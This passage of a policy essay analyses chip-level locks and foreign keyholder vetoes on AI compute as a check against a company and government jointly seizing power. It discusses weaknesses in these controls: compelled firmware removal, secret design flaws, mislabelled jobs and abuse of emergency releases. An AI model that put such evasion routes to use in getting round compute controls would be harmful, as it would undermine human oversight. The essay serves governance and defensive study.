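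Designers could also tie the model to locked chips. Petrie and colleagues describe a rule under which the numbers that make up a trained model leave a chip only in encrypted form, and only other approved chips can decrypt them. Old chips could not then run new models. But this rule needs a stronger lock than the licence does. Aarne and Petrie warn that compromising a single device may be enough to extract a model. To use 100,000 locked chips without a licence, plotters would have to unlock most of them.

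#### Training spread over many sites

Several companies already train one model in more than one data centre. Kryś and colleagues call this distributed training when one organisation coordinates it, and decentralised training when volunteers contribute machines with nobody in charge. Newer methods reduce communication between the sites, often by a factor of up to 500. Startups have used them to train models with about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, connected by ordinary internet.

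Spreading a job across many sites does not help the plotters if all the chips have locks, since each chip checks its own licence wherever it is. But it makes unlocked chips more useful, because the plotters could combine old machines from many places. Ansari cites a sceptic, Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require controlling all distributed computing.

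That goes too far for the largest models. Kryś and colleagues stress that the new methods let developers arrange compute differently but do not reduce the amount they need, and they expect the biggest companies to stay ahead. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone will ever use large numbers of home computers to train a model that is very powerful for its time.

### Who controls the chip designer

If the company and the executive branch can order the lock's maker to remove it, they may not need to break it. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, is American. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that the US government sets policy and Nvidia's responsibility is "to comply fully" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*). Huang was talking about matters such as export rules, and any large company would probably say the same. But a president could present an exemption from foreign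 licences as a matter of national security too.

The administration was also unusually close to Nvidia. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that President Trump phoned Huang twice while Huang was briefly away from the job, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the board about his return. But in Congress, senators of both parties questioned Huang sharply about smuggling, and some wanted to subpoena Nvidia's directors.

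How much a compliant designer could do depends on where the lock is. Many chips accept new firmware only if the manufacturer has signed it. This keeps outsiders from changing the firmware, but a designer under orders could replace a firmware lock with firmware that needs no licence. Companies could introduce firmware locks sooner than any other kind, but these are also the locks that the host state could most easily get a designer to remove.

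Petrie's blocks are harder to change because the licence check and the public key are part of the circuit, so an update could not replace a foreign government's key with the president's. A guarantee processor falls in between. It accepts updates, but designers can make it reject any that lack signatures from enough outside holders. An order from the host state to the designer would then not be enough to change the processor.

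That protects installed chips, but not the next generation. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that any country able to make advanced chips can gradually leave an agreement by making new ones without locks. The United States would have some difficulty doing this alone, because TSMC of Taiwan made over 90% of the world's advanced chips as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Taiwan's government could forbid TSMC from making unlocked versions, if it was willing to defy Washington. New chips would arrive too late to help in a power grab lasting weeks, unless the host state had ordered them years earlier.

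A designer could also build in a secret weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the NSA weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest publishing the designs, having experts from several countries justify every choice, and testing a random sample of finished chips. If inspectors took apart one chip in a thousand and could recognise the flaw, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one chip from a bad batch of 1,000, and over 99% for a batch of 5,000.

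For countries that do not trust each other at all, Aarne and Petrie propose putting two guarantee processors in each device, designed and made by different blocs. The device would lock if their outputs did not match. To guard against a joint power grab, one processor could come from the host state and the other from the outside holders, so an order to the American designer would affect only one of them. Aarne and Petrie suggest the security hardware might then add 10% to a chip's cost instead of 5%. They leave the technical details open, and the outside holders would need a chip industry capable of designing and making their processor.

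### Tests that could settle the dispute

Much of this disagreement is about facts that engineers could establish. Aarne and Petrie want governments to pay specialists, including intelligence agencies, to attack the production process, with rewards for those who succeed. The same approach would work for finished chips. The tests below are extrapolated from the published designs.

| Test | Result that would favour proponents | Result that would favour sceptics |
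|---|---|---|
| A state-level team attacks a prototype for months, with full design documents and the chips in its own laboratory | It frees a few chips, each through separate work | It finds one method that works on all of them |
| The designer's engineers join in, with the company's power to sign firmware | The chips reject any change that outside holders have not signed | The designer can remove the lock with an update |
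| An operator cuts off a working cluster for longer than its licence lasts | Every chip stops on time | Some of the chips keep working |
| Inspectors count the unlocked chips in the host state and measure what current models can do on them | The remaining compute supports only a small operation | It supports a large AI workforce, or the inspectors cannot rule out secret sites |

The first test should measure how many chips the team can free in a week, since breaking one chip would prove little about a cluster. The test would also need repeating whenever AI systems became much better at finding flaws.

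Attack teams from several governments would have to test the lock, because an American agency that found a way around it would have a strong reason to keep the flaw secret. A foreign keyholder that trusted the agency's report might learn of the flaw only when it tried to stop the chips and they kept running.

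## What an outside veto costs in sovereignty and security

Foreign keyholders who can stop a power grab will sometimes stop lawful work too, and how often depends on how many keys are required. In the nine-key example, six keys are domestic and three allied governments hold one each. Suppose the allies decide independently, each wrongly refuses a lawful job or fails to answer in time 5% of the time, and plotters have a 30% chance of winning each ally over. All six domestic holders sign in both cases, freely for the lawful job and under the plotters' control for the grab. These percentages are invented, but they show how one risk trades off against the other.

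At a threshold of 7, plotters need only one allied signature. All three allies refuse 34% of the time (0.7³), so the plotters succeed 66% of the time. The allies block a lawful job only if all three fail to sign, which happens about once in 8,000 jobs (0.05³). At a threshold of 9, plotters need all three allied signatures and get them about 3% of the time (0.3³). But a lawful job also needs all three, and gets them only 86% of the time (0.95³).

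| Threshold | Grab succeeds (allies independent) | Allies block a lawful job (independent) | Grab succeeds (allies together half the time) | Allies block a lawful job (together half the time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 7 | 66% | 0.01% | 48% | 2.5% |
| 8 | 22% | 0.7% | 26% | 2.9% |
| 9 | 3% | 14% | 16% | 10% |

In the last two columns, the allies follow a common lead half the time, perhaps because they all depend on the same American defence guarantee. At a threshold of 9, this makes a grab about six times as likely to succeed, since one threat can secure all three signatures. At 7, a grab becomes less likely to succeed, because plotters get fewer separate chances to find a weak ally, but the allies block lawful jobs 200 times as often. If the allies always moved together, a grab would succeed 30% of the time and they would block 5% of lawful jobs, whether the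 threshold was 7, 8 or 9.

A designer could choose a threshold by estimating how many lawful jobs each increase would block for every grab it prevents. If there are 200 large jobs a year, a 1% yearly chance that a grab captures all six domestic keys, and the allies act independently, raising the threshold from 6 to 7 blocks about 7 lawful jobs per prevented grab. Going from 7 to 8 blocks about 320, and going from 8 to 9 blocks about 14,000. If the allies act together half the time, the first figure rises to about 960 and the other two stay the same. Someone who thinks a successful grab would be permanent might accept even 14,000 blocked jobs to prevent one, but a threshold of 8 looks better on these numbers.

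Some of the blocked jobs would only be late. If four percentage points of each ally's 5% failure rate come from offices that miss a call and answer the next day, about 3% of lawful jobs stay blocked for longer at a threshold of 9, instead of 14%. But the table assumes that every domestic holder approves. If the legislature refuses at a threshold of 8, the job needs approval from all three allies.

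### Delay in a war or a cyberattack

Counting jobs gives each one equal weight, though one refusal during a war could do more harm than hundreds in peacetime. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a rough scale for judging the harm from a delay. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best public closed models had reached its score on a common index 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

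If American companies lead their Chinese competitors by about three months, a one-week wait for signatures uses up about 8% of the lead, and four in a row use up about 30%. The true lead may be longer, since labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, as Raschka notes, or shorter if Chinese companies are also holding models back. A lead on a general index is also not necessarily a lead in weapons.

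A refusal would have a limited effect, because plotters who cannot train a new model could download an open-weight one and run it on chips without locks. This would leave them about three months behind the best public models. They would lose more if the company's private model was far ahead of those.

In hacking, the gap is wider. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. But attackers do not need the best model. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received them. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity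 agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, have warned that AI is speeding up such threats.

A defender might have to wait for officials in three time zones to approve a computing job, while an attacker with a downloaded model needs no approval. Much of the defence would run on models that the keyholders had already approved, so delays would matter most when defenders needed to run a large new job, such as retraining a model that attackers had learned to fool.

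The keys would also give an enemy a new target. At a threshold of 9, cutting off one allied office would stop a job that all six domestic holders wanted to run. A government at war with the United States might find it easier to sabotage a ministry in a small allied country than a data centre in Virginia.

### Holders who want something in return

A holder can also delay on purpose. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading cluster will cost almost $21 billion in 2028. If it wears out over four years, it loses about $14 million in value a day, so an ally that holds up the cluster's work for two weeks costs the owner about $200 million. The ally knows that the owner would do better to grant any favour worth less than that.

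Sastry and colleagues, who warn about the power of veto-holders, add that well-meant efforts to give many people a veto have blocked desirable progress, including progress towards the goals the vetoes were supposed to serve. In the same way, a citizens' panel whose members distrusted all military work might refuse a job meant to find secret loyalties in military AI.

A holder can demand more for its signature when no one else can sign instead. At a threshold of 7, the company needs only one of three allies and can turn to another if the first asks too much. At 9, it needs all three, and each can demand almost the whole value of the job. Competition among allies at the lower threshold would limit what they could demand from lawful users, but it would also help plotters, who would need only the ally that asked for the least.

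Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, see some use in this leverage. They discuss mutual vetoes that states would rarely use, but that would let those behind in AI press the leaders to slow down or share their technology. An ally could make its signature conditional on safety testing or on cheap chips, which are different kinds of demand. But governments that routinely traded signatures for favours would be poor guards against a power grab, because a president would already know what each of them wanted.

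### Showing secret work to outsiders

Keyholders have to know what they are signing. If the US Navy wants to train a model to find weaknesses in a rival's submarine communications, three foreign governments would learn what it is working on from the name of the job alone. Sastry and colleagues note that some details of frontier training are known only to a select group inside an AI company, and that military data centres may be especially sensitive to disclosure. Competitors could learn from a leak how much they would have to spend to catch up.

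The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who can read the job descriptions. If each of three allies lets 20 people see them, and each person has a 0.5% chance of leaking something in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 26%. Dividing each foreign key among experts, a judge and a parliamentary committee would make it harder for a prime minister to sign alone. But if that raised the number of readers to 50 per country, the chance would rise to about 53%.

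If a company and its government try to seize power together, the risk of leaks becomes an advantage, because the plotters fear exposure. The same 150 foreigners who would endanger a submarine project might also tell a newspaper that a computing job looks like preparation for a coup. No screening process could select people who would leak only evidence of a coup, but officials could at least have a protected right to warn the host state's legislature.

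Zero-knowledge proofs could reduce how much the readers need to see, but they could not show what the job was for because, as Aarne and Petrie observe, misuse often lies in what people do with the results of a computation.

### Loss of democratic control

If a newly elected Congress voted to build a public AI service and the president and the courts approved, two allied governments could still veto it because it would hurt their own companies. American voters could not remove the ministers responsible. McGinnis (2009), in *Medellín and the Future of International Delegation*, calls this a democratic deficit and argues that international bodies are less transparent and harder to control than domestic agencies, and that undemocratic states may influence their decisions.

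McGinnis is writing about bodies that make binding decisions under American law, while a keyholder can only refuse. A Japanese official with a key could not order an American cluster to do anything. But that limit would be weak if the keys also renewed operating licences, because a refusal would then take away something Americans already had.

The legislature would need to approve each foreign holder, preferably with votes from both parties. If a president could choose the holders through an international agreement, he or she could pick the governments most likely to consent to a power grab. *Presidential Power over International Law* (Hathaway, 2009) argues that Congress gradually gave presidents so much power to make such agreements that the executive branch can now make law alone on a huge range of subjects.

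Supporters of an outside veto reply that states already accept binding limits. Over 190 countries joined the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets international inspectors search private property in the United States. Frazier (2025) notes in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* that many countries have relied on American chips or Chinese models and so have given up some control over their own AI systems. An American president can already cut off another country's supply of chips, so a foreign key would subject the United States to some of the dependence that other countries already live with.

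Opponents can answer that few states accept such limits on their main means of defence. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers weapons that its members have renounced, and the Montreal Protocol covers refrigerants and pesticides. Ansari points out that even the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites with the consent of their governments, cannot switch them off remotely. Frazier expects countries to become less willing to tolerate any dependence on others for AI as AI becomes central to national power, and reports that Canada and others had become wary of buying American F-35 fighters that would be serviced in the United States.

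Opponents of an outside veto have the stronger case when they predict that the United States would refuse one. States that have let others control part of their defence, as Britain did with the Thor missiles, mostly did so because a stronger ally offered them something they lacked. Whether the United States should accept a veto is less clear. If an AI company and the government seized power together, voters would lose all control over national policy, perhaps permanently, so some might reasonably give up a little control to guard against that. They would want to know that they were giving up only a little and that the veto would work, and nobody has yet built a chip lock that could assure them of this.

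### Whether American law would allow it

An outside veto could enter American law through a treaty, a statute or both. The main obstacle is the nondelegation doctrine, under which Congress may not give away its power to make law. The doctrine is weak for domestic agencies. Courts ask only whether Congress gave the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Supreme Court struck down two laws in 1935 for lacking one and none from then until 2012, according to the Harvard Law Review note *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* (2012).

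Courts have been more suspicious of bodies abroad. The Montreal Protocol let its members jointly decide who could go on using methyl bromide, a pesticide used on strawberries and tomatoes. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to treat one of those decisions as binding American law, because doing so would raise "serious constitutional questions". According to the Harvard note, both the treaty and the statute were unambiguous. A court might well be just as reluctant to treat a foreign body's decision about military computing as binding.

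Two years later, in *Medellín v. Texas*, the Supreme Court held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice did not bind American courts, and that the president acting alone could not make it binding. McGinnis reads the case as requiring Congress or the Senate to say clearly when an outside body's decisions have force in American law. The ruling left open whether the Constitution allows them to delegate that power. McGinnis sets out four possible answers: courts could permit every such delegation, forbid every one, permit those stated clearly in a statute or treaty, or permit only those made by treaty.

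McGinnis prefers to require a treaty, because the two-thirds Senate vote would partly make up for the loss of democratic control. Under that rule, 34 of the 100 senators could keep foreign keys out of American law. *The Controlled Substances Act* (2023) also takes a strict view, arguing that Congress went beyond what the Constitution allows by making the attorney general restrict a drug when a treaty requires it.

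Other scholars favor more lenient court review. The Harvard note argues that courts should treat international delegations like domestic ones, since extra scrutiny would stop the country from solving problems that cross borders. *Major Questions About International Agreements* adds that Congress cannot give a president detailed instructions for negotiating with foreign governments, and that striking down an agreement could put the United States in breach of international law.

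Part of this debate might not apply to a compute key. The Harvard note defines an international delegation as letting an international body create obligations with the force of American law. A foreign holder who declines to sign stops the chip from running but creates no obligation. A judge could still call the difference artificial if Congress has also banned chips without locks, because the holder would then decide, by refusing, what an American company may do.

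#### Vetoes over the president and the military

A rule for commercial data centres would have a stronger legal basis than one for the Pentagon's data centres. The Congressional Research Service (2023) explains that Congress's influence over international agreements depends on whether their subject falls under its own powers, such as foreign commerce, or under powers that belong only to the president. A president could argue that a foreign veto over military computing interferes with the role of commander-in-chief. Congress could reply that it decides what equipment the armed forces buy and has chosen chips with locks.

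The Constitution also sets out how the United States must appoint officials who exercise significant federal power. John Yoo, who later wrote the first legal opinions for the Bush surveillance programme, argued in 1998 that the Chemical Weapons Convention breached these rules. Opponents of an outside veto could make the same argument against requiring the Navy to get a foreign official's signature.

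Private holders, such as a rival company or a citizens' panel, would face a separate version of the nondelegation doctrine that limits giving government power to private parties. Domestic holders can also face legal challenges. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not give one of its chambers a veto over executive decisions, and a key held by a legislative committee looks much like such a veto. A key held by a court might be easier to defend, because judges already approve searches and wiretaps in advance.

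#### Whether a president could withdraw

Presidents have ended treaties without asking the Senate. Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan this way, and in 1979 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge by members of Congress without deciding whether he had the power to do so. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving the six months' notice it required. A president might therefore be able to leave a treaty on compute keys without the Senate's consent, even though approving it would take 67 senators.

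A statute is harder for a president to escape, because only Congress can repeal it. In 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or a new law. A treaty on keys, backed by a similar statute, would be the strongest legal form. The executive could still ignore the statute if its own lawyers called it unconstitutional, as happened with surveillance in 2001. But neither a withdrawal nor a legal opinion would supply the missing signature, so the president would still have to break the locks or wait for new chips.

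### Making the veto cheaper

Designers could require outside keys only for a short list of uses, such as training the largest models or putting AI in command of armed forces. Sastry and colleagues recommend a similar limit on compute controls in general, reserving them for risks that justify checks in advance. If only 10 of the 200 yearly jobs were on the list, the allies would block about 1.4 of them a year at a threshold of 9. They would block about as many at a threshold of 8 if every job needed their signature, but a power grab that required a listed job would then succeed 22% of the time instead of 3%.

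Plotters would respond by describing their job as work that isn't on the short list. If this had a 20% chance of succeeding, their overall chance of success would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.027, or about 22%, and the short list would lose its advantage. The real chance may be higher than 20%, because the company writes the job descriptions and the executive classifies them.

Outside holders might instead have the power to delay a job but not to forbid it. Britain's House of Lords has had roughly this power since 1911, and can now delay most laws that the elected House of Commons wants for about a year. A two-week hold on compute would limit what an ally could demand and leave the final decision with the country's own institutions. Each hold would also use up about 15% of a three-month lead in AI. Plotters could plan around the delay by submitting the job two weeks early, in a quiet month and under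 a title that attracts little attention. The delay would help only if the ally had to publish its reasons and someone in the host state still had the power to act on them.

Reciprocal keys would make countries more careful about refusing each other's computing jobs. If the United States held a key to British clusters and Britain held one to American clusters, a British minister would be more reluctant to block an American job over a trade dispute. Aarne and Petrie compare such mutual vetoes to a less explosive form of deterrence, in which states restrain each other's AI projects by being able to disable them.

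If an American president and an AI company tried to seize power together and needed Britain's signature, the president could threaten to use the American key to stop the computers that run British banks and hospitals. A few days without them would hurt Britain far more than it would hurt plotters who expected to rule for decades. Two leaders could also agree to sign for each other's seizure of power. Exempting essential services from reciprocal keys would weaken the threat but wouldn't prevent such a deal.

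Expiry dates on foreign keys would reassure legislators who feared a permanent loss of sovereignty, and would let them drop an ally whose government had become authoritarian. But the host state's leaders could also get rid of the keys by waiting for them to expire, or by using a friendly majority to block renewal. Waiting would be even easier than what the United States did to end Britain's veto over the atomic bomb.

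Staggering the expiry dates would prevent all the keys from lapsing at once, but the scheme would need a rule for whether the threshold changes when a key expires. If one of the three allied keys expires and the threshold stays at 8, plotters need both remaining allies and succeed 9% of the time, while the allies block about 10% of lawful jobs. If the threshold drops to 7, which a president could present as a technical adjustment, plotters need only one of the two and succeed 51% of the time.

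#### Emergency release

An emergency release is the most tempting exception to the allies' veto and the easiest to abuse. It would let the domestic keyholders run any job for, say, 72 hours without waiting for the allies, and would automatically tell every keyholder, legislators of all parties and the public that they had used it. This would almost completely address the worry about cyberattacks. But if the company and the government were seizing power together, the executive branch would declare the emergency and control the evidence for it. It might also create an emergency, as South Korean prosecutors accused President Yoon of trying to do with drones over Pyongyang.

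Disclosure is a weak deterrent if it comes after the machines have started, and plotters might prevent it. If the chips send a notice through the data centre's network, the company can block it by cutting the connection. Designers could keep the release code abroad, on a computer that gives it to the domestic holders only if it publishes their request at the same time. Plotters could not then get the code in secret. However, an enemy who cut the undersea cables would also keep the code from honest defenders, during the kind of attack the release was meant for. A spare copy in a safe at home would solve that problem, but the president's police could open the safe and take the code in secret.

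Limits on the release would help somewhat. At the speeds assumed earlier, 100,000 H100 chips would reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold for training within the 72 hours. The release could therefore be restricted to running models that outsiders had examined and all the holders had approved, and a second release within three months could require an allied signature. A single release might still be enough for plotters, since Yoon's martial law lasted about six hours and a better-prepared president with a willing company might not need the full three days.
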